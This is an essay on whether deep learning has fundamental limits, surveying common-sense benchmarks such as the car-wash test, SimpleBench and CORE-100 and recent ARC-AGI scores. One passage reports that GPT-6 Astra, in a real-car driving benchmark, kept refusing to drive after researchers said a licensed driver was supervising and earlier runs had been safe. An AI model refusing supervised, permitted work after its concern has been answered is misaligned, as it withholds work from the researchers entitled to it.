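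Skalse suspects that the same thing happens with more important abilities. Anyone who can think of a blue block on a red block can also think of a red block on a blue one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded from this that thoughts must be built from parts according to rules, much as sentences are. Skalse doubts that *gradient descent*, which trains neural networks through small corrections, would naturally produce such a structure. A related argument is that networks resemble fixed circuits, while intelligence requires something more like programs, which can apply one operation to any value of a variable. Skalse grants that attention may overcome this limitation, and is confused by Fodor's argument, finding it fairly persuasive but its conclusion suspiciously strong.

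A commenter on the post replied that most of these arguments would also show that *people* aren't intelligent. The varying strengths of connections between brain cells don't look much like the structure of a sentence, and a brain has a finite number of connections, just as a circuit does. Skalse answered that brains don't start out blank and probably don't learn by gradient descent, so they could end up with different wiring. That may be so, but it makes the argument a guess about what gradient descent tends to find. The commenter guessed differently, because predicting text very well may be so hard that only a network with the right structure can do it. Skalse's best evidence was that GPT-3 could play decent chess but couldn't find its way through a maze of about five locations described in words. That was a reasonable sign of memorisation in GPT-3, but it is poor evidence about models that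 can complete days of engineering work.

Scale could hide a limit on training very well. Skalse imagines a program that stores all its training text and predicts each word by looking up what came next, guessing if it finds no match. With an absurd amount of text, it would eventually predict as well as anyone could ask, without any understanding. Neural networks are much less crude, but more data still turns unfamiliar cases into familiar ones, so a network that had learned a huge collection of special cases would look better every year. Its failures would move to rarer and rarer cases, which from the outside might look a lot like learning the general rule.

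Skalse also lists methods that improved for a while and then stopped. Decision trees, which classify things by asking a series of simple questions, can get 45% on a standard set of small photographs, but nobody can get them to 99%. A search method that beats everyone at chess isn't enough for Go. A ladder gets taller as you add material, but you can't build one to the moon. These examples are fair warnings, but they come from methods we already know failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often a method that has got as far as deep learning will stop improving.

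### Learning from less

A child has heard fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. At the usual rate of three-quarters of a word per token, GPT-6 Astra's training text comes to at least 7.5 trillion words, or 75,000 times as many as the child has heard.

The comparison is a bit unfair to the model. A child also sees, touches and drops things, and has a brain that evolved for the job. And the model learns a lot that no child does, including dozens of languages, case law and organic chemistry. Even with a generous allowance for all this, a very large gap remains.

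Researchers have tried to find out how much training text is necessary. In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, teams train language models on 100 million words or fewer. The best models in the 2024 round were good at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but they did only somewhat better than guessing on a test of basic knowledge about objects, places and people. Learning grammar seems to take much less text than learning common sense, at least for a network trained only on text.

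Driving shows a similar gap. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the AI news publication *Transformer*, the writer recalls needing 50 supervised hours as a teenager to qualify for a Florida driving licence. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions of simulated ones, and still sometimes drive in circles for no obvious reason. But the writer had already spent more than a decade learning how objects move and what pedestrians do. Those 50 hours are closer to fine-tuning than to training from scratch, and a language model can also pick up a new task from a few examples after its main training.

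Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, makes a similar point in the article. He suggests that people may be better only at learning what is relevant in the human world, not at learning in general. Being good at recognising faces, for example, doesn't help anyone predict how a protein will fold.

If deep learning is limited by its need for data, models should be weak wherever examples are scarce or expensive to collect, however strong they are elsewhere. Scale hides this limitation in any subject with plenty of text. Developers can also get around it where a program can check the answers, because the model can then produce its own practice material. This is harder for jobs where nobody can tell for months whether a decision was right. The limitation is fundamental only if ordinary improvements can't make learning efficient enough for those jobs, and nobody has shown that they can't.

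### Learning after training

Developers fix a language model's weights when they finish training it. The model can use whatever is in its current input, but it starts each conversation with the same weights. Someone who spends a year in a job learns the job, but answering a million questions about it doesn't change the model's weights.

The obvious remedy is to keep training, but this can cause *catastrophic forgetting*. A network uses the same weights for many abilities. If new training contains only, say, one company's accounts, each correction reduces the error on those accounts, and nothing prevents it from damaging the weights that the network relied on for French. Mixing in old examples and penalizing changes to important weights both help, but *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* judged that such methods fell far short of what human-level cognition would need.

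Commenters replied that OpenAI could collect useful material from its users' conversations and fine-tune on it, so that the system as a whole would learn even if the model didn't. Developers can do this, though it is slower and less personal than how an employee learns. Commenters also pointed out that people forget things too. They do, but learning one skill, such as riding a bicycle, doesn't usually make people forget another, such as swimming.

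Scale also hides this limit through longer inputs and better notes. A harness can save what a model found out on Monday and put it back into the input on Tuesday. Kolaitis and Sengupta give the example of a real model that can take in 256,000 tokens at once, which is about two long novels. That is enough for many projects, but on longer ones the notes eventually outgrow the space, and the model has to work from summaries of summaries. Notes are also a poor way to pass on a skill, such as playing the violin. A limit on continued learning would therefore be almost invisible in tests made of separate questions, but would show up in work that lasts for months.

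### What the builders of other designs think is missing

Transformer's article describes the alternatives that several well-known researchers have left large AI companies to work on. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doesn't think scaling language models will be enough to reach human-level AI. He thinks they lack a good *world model*, an internal model of how the world works that predicts what an action will lead to. His design, JEPA, predicts a compressed description of what will happen rather than the exact words or pixels, so it doesn't have to predict irrelevant detail. A robot using one version learned to move objects it had never seen before. LeCun's company has raised over $1 billion.

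David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, thinks the problem is imitating humans. His AlphaZero program became superhuman at chess without studying any human games. He has raised over $1 billion to build systems that learn from their own experience rather than copy human data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is less specific. He called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

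If LeCun or Silver is right, deep learning may have no fundamental limitation. Both still train layered neural networks, so they object to what the networks predict and where the networks' experience comes from. The limit would apply to language models, and a different kind of deep learning would overcome it. In the argument about common sense, this mainly challenges premise 3, that further progress will come from the same kind of method.

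The new designs have a data problem too. Oliver Cameron, who runs a company that builds world models, compares the current ones to GPT-2. Improving them will take enormous amounts of video of ordinary tasks, and some startups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. Some evidence, though mixed, suggests that networks trained to predict sequences form world models without these designs.

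Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, argues that deep learning itself is limited. He compares a language model to a very dense net. More data and more weights make the mesh finer, but there are always holes. He argues that people can add new concepts to their thinking and connect them with old ones, while a trained model can only recombine what it has stored. His company therefore combines language models with symbolic methods. In a demonstration, its system designed a strong, flexible and light sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. The article's writer and editor asked Claude Opus 4.8 for the same thing and got designs that looked passable to them. Researchers had also been publishing papers on such structures for decades.

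Cao's claim has become difficult to defend since models started proving major theorems. These proofs may only recombine known methods, and Fortnow's account of Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof mentions two, a rank argument and diagonalisation. But a lot of human mathematics also recombines known methods, and if doing so can settle a question that had been open since the 1970s, the gaps in what it can reach must be rather small or in unusual places.

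Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, even though his company is spending heavily on scaling. That leaves about the same chance that existing techniques plus some ordinary innovation will be enough.

### Which limits would have blocked common sense

The limit on computation would have blocked very little common sense. Everyday questions are short, and few need a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. The car-wash question needs perhaps two or three steps. A network confined to TC⁰ could answer most such questions and still lose track of the ball in a long enough cup game, so common sense is weak evidence that networks can compute whatever intelligence requires. The mathematics of chain of thought is better evidence.

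A severe limit on training would have blocked common sense. If gradient descent could find only memorised answers and rules of thumb that stopped working just outside the training data, models would fail in everyday situations that nobody had described in quite the same way. Chollet's 2017 argument and Skalse's doubts about Fodor's kind of structure both point to such failures. A milder limit could have gone unnoticed, because the training text covers so much of everyday life that a model needs to generalise only a short distance.

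If people had written less, a lack of data would have kept language models from learning common sense. It largely did for models trained on 100 million words, but training on trillions of words overcame that limit.

Common sense is no evidence about whether a system can keep learning, as the example of the person with amnesia suggests. So q, the chance that a limit would have taken effect by the time networks acquired common sense, depends on which limit someone has in mind. It is close to zero for someone who doubts that networks can learn on the job, and well above one half for someone who thought they could only memorise.

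## Common sense and the evidence that models have it

Whether premise 2 is true depends on what counts as common sense. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) describes it as basic knowledge of time, space, physical interactions and people. Many of the paper's examples sound almost silly. For instance, nobody who has run out of lettuce thinks of making a salad from a polyester shirt, and if you stick a pin into a carrot, the hole is in the carrot, not the pin. Ernest Davis is a computer scientist, and Gary Marcus is the cognitive scientist who expected deep learning to have trouble with abilities that most children have by school age.

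Common sense includes at least three kinds of knowledge:

- Everyday physics, as with the pin and the carrot.
- Other people's minds. In *The Godfather*, a film producer called Woltz finds the severed head of his horse in his bed. Viewers work out that Tom Hagen, who arranged it, expected Woltz to realise that Hagen could just as easily have him killed.
- The unstated purpose of a request. If a guest asks a robot waiter for wine and the glass has a dead cockroach in it, the robot shouldn't pour, although the guest said nothing about cockroaches.

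Answering the car-wash question requires a little physics, since the car won't move by itself, but mainly requires understanding why the person is going.

A model can also have common sense to different degrees. It may *have* the knowledge, and answer correctly when asked directly whether a car has to be at the car wash. It may *apply* the knowledge unprompted, when the question mentions only the distance to the car wash. Or it may apply it *reliably*, however the question is worded. People who disagree about whether models have common sense are often testing for different degrees of it.

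### Winograd schemas and their successors

Davis and Marcus discuss a well-known sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city council refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the council, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know that councils refuse permits to prevent trouble and that demonstrators sometimes want to cause it.

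Such a pair of sentences is called a *Winograd schema*. It works well as a test because the two sentences share nearly all their words. A program that picks the council because councils tend to be the subject of sentences about permits will pick it both times and get one wrong. In 2012, Hector Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a collection of these schemas as a test of machine intelligence.

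The pairing doesn't remove every cue. In one schema, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" removed in the first version and repaired in the second. People talk about removing trees and repairing roofs, so a program that uses only which words tend to appear together can get both versions right.

Researchers designed later tests to filter out such cues. For WinoGrande, in 2019, they paid online workers to write tens of thousands of similar problems, then used a program to discard those that a simple classifier could solve from word associations. In HellaSwag, from the same year, a model must choose which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday situation. The researchers generated the wrong endings with a neural network and kept those that other networks had trouble telling from the real ones.

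But a filter can remove only the cues that the filtering network can find, and the next generation of networks was much larger. By 2019, transformers trained on similar problems answered about 90% of the original Winograd schemas correctly. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports that leading models have since come close to human performance on most of the older common-sense tests. The tests also turned out to be rather messy. Some of HellaSwag's machine-written endings are ungrammatical, and some items have more than one reasonable answer. Passing them was therefore weaker evidence of common sense than their builders had hoped, but it was still some evidence. In 2015, Davis and Marcus had complained that the field had essentially no benchmarks for common sense.

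### The car-wash test

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich describes how the company Opper, which sells access to many AI models through one gateway, ran the car-wash question on a larger scale after it spread in February 2026. Each model received the question, with the car wash 50 metres away, and no other instructions. It had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning.

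On a single run, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". Wunderlich then ran every model ten more times:

| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5 (7) |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (4) |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Nearly all the wrong answers had the same explanation, that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Some came very close to the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go into the car wash anyway, but then chose "walk". Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

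Right answers didn't always come from sound reasoning. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive", arguing that walking burns calories, which people replace with food that takes energy to produce. In the ten later runs it made the same argument but concluded "walk" every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, older model, was one of five models with a perfect record, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro usually failed. The smaller model probably just leans towards "drive", which happens to be correct here, rather than understanding cars better.

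Opper also had a survey company put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". That is close to GPT-5's seven out of ten, but the survey didn't ask each person ten times, so we don't know whether the other 28.5% would have kept saying "walk". Most of them surely know that a car wash needs a car, but they only had to press one of two buttons and had little reason to think about it. The same explanation could apply to a model, but it's less plausible for the 33 models that were wrong all ten times.

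### Three explanations of the failure

Some people blamed the question for being unclear. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at the company, who sees such challenges as tests of whether a model can work out what the user means. She thinks a wrong answer is unsurprising if the wording is unclear. But this question is fairly clear. The car could already be at the car wash, or the person could want to ask about prices first, though hardly anyone would read it that way. Nearly all the wrong answers were about the short distance and saving fuel, not about any such possibility.

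Another explanation is that the models answered too quickly. Chris Hay, also at IBM, says the failures typically come from smaller models or ones with "thinking" switched off. Opper's results partly support this. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking, which also reasons before it answers, was right only twice, and Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right.

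Tang's *BrainBench* also suggests that haste is not the main problem. It has 100 questions like the car-wash one, such as whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the problem or phone the provider. Extra thinking raised the score by only about 3 percentage points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It helped a lot on questions about what people mean socially and made GPT-5.4 worse at everyday physics, but each category has only five questions, so these differences may be noise.

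The remaining explanation is that models lack common sense, or at least the part needed for the question. Testing this requires knowing why a model answers "drive". It may have taken into account that the car has to be there, or it may simply tend to favor driving.

### Changing the question so that the answer should change

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities using the idea behind Winograd schemas. It pairs each question with a version in which the hidden condition no longer applies. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk. A model that always says "drive" gets the original question right and the gift-card question wrong.

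In one experiment they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) preferred each answer. Their score is

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

so a positive score favours walking. If a model really made the decision depend on the car, s would be negative at every distance, because nobody can wash a car that is at home. For comparison, the researchers asked about going to a coffee shop, where the distance *should* matter.

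In all seven models, the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve but was lower. Needing the car shifted the answer towards driving by a roughly constant amount, and a short distance shifted it back towards walking. Six of the seven answered "walk" at short range and switched to "drive" only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, was right at every distance, but only because it favoured walking so weakly. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its score was just +0.9. The car wash lowered the score by about 2.5 on average, to roughly −1.6, which is odds of about five to one in favour of driving.

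This experiment forced the models to answer at once, so its results describe their quick responses. For a fairer test, Li and colleagues wrote 100 new pairs of everyday scenarios, called CORE-100, and tested ten models on them at their normal reasoning settings. The two versions of a scenario differ by as little as one word. In one pair, the object is a couch in one version, which is far too heavy to carry, and a lamp in the other. Five people judged every version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of them agreed on the right action in each version.

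Let p_A be how often a model picks the more demanding action (such as driving) when the hidden condition applies, and p_R how often it does so when the condition doesn't apply. The difference, S = p_A − p_R, is 1 for a model that picks the action whenever the condition applies and never otherwise, and 0 for one that picks it equally often in both cases.

| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
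| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

These results are more favourable to the models than the car-wash test was. The pairs were new, and a fixed habit gives S = 0 however well it does on one half of them. Most of the ten models scored far higher than that, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the people. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because the same people's judgements decided which pairs to keep. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but in 18% of cases it acted on conditions that didn't apply, a mistake that the usual kind of test hides.

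The original problem hasn't gone away, though. On questions where some object has to be at the destination, the ten models chose the right action 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more for every other kind of hidden condition. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. Two models had almost no trouble with any of the categories, so this doesn't look like a limit on what a language model can do. But the researchers ran the test in July 2026, five months after the original question had become famous, and most models were still specifically weak on that kind of question.

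### Knowing and using

Several experiments suggest that models have the relevant knowledge but don't always use it. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* tested ways to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got the car-wash question wrong 20 times out of 20. Telling Claude about the car, including the car's model and where it was parked, raised the score to 30%. Instructing Claude to write down the situation and the task before choosing an action raised the score to 85%, without giving it any new information. Once the text contained the goal, Claude usually drew the right conclusion.

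The improvement is fragile. A long prompt can undo it, whereas a person who knows that the car has to come along doesn't forget it after reading a long document. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same instructions on their own got the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer "drive" 100 times out of 100. When they were part of a long prompt of the kind companies use in their products, the score fell to 30% with one prompt and 0% with another.

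Wu and colleagues argue more generally that models have common-sense knowledge and that misleading details suppress it. In their questions, someone wants help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today, and the request includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go along with the request in 54.8% of cases, and eight of the 12 did so in fewer than 30%. The researchers selected questions that models got wrong, so the low scores themselves are not very informative.

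In some of the failures, the model mentioned the problem and then supplied the impossible plan anyway. Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and asked about the fact alone, without the task. Every model answered more than 90% of these questions correctly, which is not very surprising, since it had already mentioned the problem in each case. Between 29% and 60% of the four models' answers never mentioned the problem, and the researchers didn't ask again about those. I would be surprised if a model that can explain what a colander is for didn't know that slotted spoons leak, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

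A reminder to check first whether a task is feasible raised the model's score on these questions considerably. But every question in the set describes something impossible, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. On the CORE-100 pairs, Li and colleagues tried three kinds of reminder on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved S, by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions mostly made it more cautious, including when there was no reason for caution.

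Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of two open-weight models. The classifier identified whether the hidden condition applied with 94.5% accuracy for one model and 88% for the other, even though the models' answers often ignored the condition. This fits the idea that the knowledge is present but unused. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the two versions of each question also differ in wording, which the classifier may have picked up on.

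### Newer models

The exact car-wash question is no longer very useful as a test. Danilevsky says that models have learned it from the web, and when Opper retested models with it, one answer cited the models that had passed the published test as a reason to drive.

SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about space, time and social situations, shows the trend more clearly. It has 213 six-option questions, and a model's score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% in November 2025. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* lists Claude Fable at 81.9%, just under the human average of 83.7%. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, according to *SimpleBench* (2026), a summary of the leaderboard by the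 browser company Tabbit.

So the title of SimpleBench's page is out of date. The models' lead over people is not very meaningful, though, because the human average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. Even if all 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would put that average anywhere from about 79% to 89%. The models' progress is much clearer, since the best score more than doubled in two years on questions designed to be easy for people and hard for language models.

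*BrainBench* shows a similar jump between generations, from 39.7% for GPT-4o to 70.7% for GPT-5.4. It also measures reliability across repeated runs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, answered correctly 80.3% of the time but was right on every run for only 74% of the questions. For the small GPT-4o Mini, the figures were 39.7% and 24%. Better models are therefore more consistent as well as more accurate, but in the spring of 2026 even the best one sometimes answered the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another.

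### Seeing and acting

All of this evidence is about text, but Davis and Marcus were also concerned with pictures and robots. They use a photograph of the cook Julia Child's kitchen to show how much a viewer infers beyond what is visible. There must be a table under the yellow tablecloth, something is presumably holding up the scissors on the wall, and the tap probably has a hot-water knob behind the dish rack. In 2015 they thought films were so much harder that it wasn't feasible even to attempt a program that could reliably follow one.

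Chatbots that accept photos and live video can still misinterpret what they are shown. The IBM article describes a test by Phil Nguyen, a comedian who makes videos about chatbots. He told several of them that a friend had given him a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, and asked how to drink from it. The cup was upside down and only needed to be turned over, but the chatbots said it was impossible to drink from. ChatGPT repeated this when he showed it a photo. When he turned the cup over on camera, it concluded that the cup must be reversible. The video is not a controlled experiment, and the question was misleading, but a child who saw the cup would probably have realized it was upside down without being told.

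Driving is a more demanding test, because a wrong belief leads to a wrong movement. *DrivingBench* (2026) gave general-purpose models control of a real Toyota Corolla on a course marked with coloured cones. In one failed attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misread the boundary cones, reported that the car was safely centred between a green cone and a red one, and sent it straight ahead for ten seconds. This looks like a failure of perception more than of common sense, since a person who knows that cars should stay between the cones could make the same mistake in bad light.

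The newer GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive at all. It had sometimes driven when the prompt included the information that the car was real, but it consistently refused when the same information came from one of its tools. It still refused when the researchers added that a licensed driver had a foot over the brake and that the car had already completed more than ten supervised runs. The refusals may be quite sensible, but they leave the model's driving ability untested.

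The evidence that models have physical common sense is therefore weaker than the evidence that they have common sense in text. We would expect this from Moravec's paradox and from the training data, since people rarely write down how things look from the driver's seat. To avoid sweeping up the cat, a robot has to recognise it, predict where it will go and stop in time. A text model that can say one shouldn't sweep up cats has shown only a small part of what the robot needs.

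### Marcus's case and the replies to it

Davis and Marcus listed five obstacles to giving a computer common sense:

- Nobody understood many of the subjects involved, such as how people plan or deal with one another.
- Situations that look simple can have a complicated logical structure, like the scene with the horse's head.
- Common-sense conclusions are usually plausible and not certain.
- It was unclear how general the rules should be. A rule about pins and carrots might also cover nails in wood, but a pin in water makes a hole that fills up at once.
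- There is a "long tail" of situations that are individually rare but together very common.

Most of these were obstacles for people who wanted to write common sense down. The largest such project, Cyc, began in 1984, and its public version contained about two million facts by 2015, but Davis and Marcus found no systematic evaluation of what it could do. Programs that collected facts from the web had different problems. One program assigned about 90% confidence to the claim that "illustrations of swollen lymph nodes" is a lymph node.

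Deep learning made the missing theories unnecessary, because a network can learn to handle pins, carrots and water without anyone deciding how general the rule should be. Davis and Marcus doubted that any "silver bullet" would easily solve the problems of common sense. Training on enormous amounts of text wasn't easy, but it came much closer to one than they expected.

The long tail is still a good description of what goes wrong. Walking is nearly always the right way to go 50 metres, and the exceptions are rare enough that a model can do well in training while mostly ignoring them. Marcus complained in 2015 that programs used statistics as a substitute for understanding. Google Translate correctly translated "The electrician is working", but when a few more words separated "electrician" from "working", its German version said that the electrician was *functioning* properly. Choosing to walk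 just because the distance is short is the same kind of mistake at a higher level. Someone who shares Marcus's view can reasonably say that models still substitute statistics for understanding, even though the substitute has become much better.

People make these mistakes too, as the 28.5% who chose "walk" did, so an occasional wrong answer doesn't prove a lack of common sense. But human error doesn't explain why most models have more trouble with objects that must be present than with other hidden conditions. Human raters had to agree on those questions for them to be included, so they can't have been very confusing to people.

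The paired questions are stronger evidence that models don't rely only on a cue such as distance. If they did, changing a couch into a lamp would not affect their answers, but it usually changes them in the right way. Their success is also fairly broad. On an earlier set of 142 questions with hidden conditions, 14 models averaged 84.2%, and they were right more than 80% of the time about whether the available means could do the job. Marcus was wrong to think that deep learning was a long way from using knowledge of what objects are for.

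Davis and Marcus also wrote that AI systems often reach a mediocre level quickly and then improve more and more slowly, because the rare cases are so numerous. Progress on SimpleBench doesn't seem to have slowed this way so far. But its 213 fixed questions can't include many of the rare cases in everyday life, where new ones keep arising.

### The sense in which premise 2 is true

Models clearly have a great deal of common-sense knowledge, at least of the kind that people write about. The best models usually apply it unprompted, including to people's intentions and the unstated purpose of a question. They don't yet apply it as reliably as their performance on harder subjects would suggest, and there is too little evidence about physical common sense outside text to conclude much.

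Unprompted use of common sense matters most to the argument about limits. A severe limit on training should show up in new scenarios that require a fact without mentioning it, and models now do too well on those for such a limit to be likely. Their performance so far is still compatible with a limit on reliability, where a model would answer most everyday questions correctly but never stop making strange mistakes on a few percent of them.

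## Abstract reasoning and the puzzle tests built to measure it

A model that can answer whether someone could carry a lamp or a couch has been trained on many sentences about lamps and couches, so it is hard to know how much of its common sense comes from reasoning. Tests of abstract reasoning are designed to remove this advantage by using patterns of coloured cells that follow a newly invented rule.

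The best-known tests of this kind are in François Chollet's ARC-AGI series, which began in 2019. On the latest test, ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from below 1% in March 2026 to nearly 100% in September. How well these scores measure abstract reasoning depends on what the models had already learned and how much information the software around them let them retain.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

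Suppose two people play a card game equally well, but one learned it in five hands and the other in five thousand. Most people would call the faster learner more intelligent, unless she had grown up playing nearly the same game.

Chollet followed the same reasoning in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill. Skill at a single task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can increase that skill by building in knowledge or supplying more practice. A chess program that needed millions of games against itself to learn may beat everyone and still be a slow learner. The ARC Prize Foundation accordingly defines human-level general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

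If intelligence is defined as how efficiently a system learns new skills, extra data might keep raising a model's skill without making it more intelligent. But efficiency isn't all that matters, since an employer who needs contracts checked doesn't care how many contracts the checker had to read to learn the job.

A test of learning efficiency has to control both prior knowledge and experience. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* how the grid puzzles attempt this. A solver should need only *core knowledge*, the basic ideas about objects, shapes and small numbers that children typically have before the age of four. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so practice on one should help little with the next, and each comes with only a few examples. If all test-takers start with the same relevant knowledge and see the same examples, differences in their scores reflect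 how efficiently they learn. Most disagreements about ARC scores are about whether those conditions hold.

### Solving a grid puzzle

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle usually has about three pairs of example grids and then a test grid. A grid can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has to produce the whole output grid and gets two attempts.

Here is a made-up puzzle in the same style, on a black background:

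| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | A red square of four cells and a single blue cell | A blue square of four cells |
| Example 2 | A green line of three cells and a single yellow cell | A yellow line of three cells |
| Example 3 | A purple cross of five cells and an orange bar of two | An orange cross of five cells |
| Test | A blue L of three cells and a green rectangle of six | ? |

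After example 1, the rule could be that red turns blue. Example 2 contains no red, which rules this out. It suggests instead that the larger shape takes the colour of the single cell, which then disappears. Example 3 has no single cell, but the idea still works if the *smaller shape* supplies the colour. So in the test, the rectangle turns blue and the L disappears.

Another rule, which fits just as well, is to count the cells of each colour, change the more common colour to the rarer one, and delete the cells that originally had the rarer one. This rule doesn't involve shapes, and it would be a natural one for a language model, which usually receives the grids as rows of digits. The two rules give different answers for a grid with one red square of four cells and three separate blue bars of two cells each. Someone who thinks in shapes turns the square blue and removes the bars, while someone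 who counts cells finds six blue and four red, and so turns the bars red and removes the square. So a right answer doesn't prove that the solver found the rule the designer intended.

### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids but harder rules. A solver may have to apply several rules in order, or work out what a symbol means from its role in the puzzle. On average, people solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in about 30 seconds and an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle in about five minutes.

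ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and must work out what counts as winning. In one game, the player has to copy a small picture shown in the corner by turning a container the right way round and then dipping it in paint.

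The games draw on a little more core knowledge than the grids. They rely on simple physics, such as gravity and bouncing, and on the idea that some objects act with a purpose. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, they tested whether one program could play both with much less code than two separate programs. They also rejected any level that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and these are easier than the private ones and share few ideas with them.

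The scoring counts moves. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the model takes a, the model's score for the level is roughly

(h ÷ a)².

If the baseline for a level is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores nothing. Later levels count for more, and beating the baseline earns a small bonus that can't push a game's score above 100%. A low total can mean that a model couldn't finish the levels or that it finished many of them slowly.

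### The scores since 2020

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for years. In 2020, the first competition winner scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The record was 30% in 2023, according to ARC Prize. It reached 53.5% in 2024 through *test-time training*, which adjusts a network's weights on a puzzle's examples before the network answers. Base models without such help did poorly throughout this period. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, did better, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

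Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at 81 cents per puzzle. With a harness from the company Poetiq that had the model revise its answers repeatedly, it scored 54% at about $31 per puzzle. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November.

Entries in the foundation's annual competition run offline on limited hardware, so competitors can't use the big companies' models. The winning ARC-AGI-2 score in 2025 was 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won this year with 91.25% and that three other teams also passed 85%. The ARC-AGI-3 winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

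*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, which uses an open language model with 176 billion weights, compressed to run on four modest graphics processors. For each grid puzzle, several copies of the model separately write and test programs that turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids. Another copy then inspects the solutions and revises the answers. This method scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In the games, the model tests its guesses with short runs of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. The version for games scored 75.56% without any training on the test games. Frieder credits the results to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

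The large companies' models improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-3. The table shows their scores on private games, both with ARC Prize's standard harness and with one that uses the provider's own methods for managing memory.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
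| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

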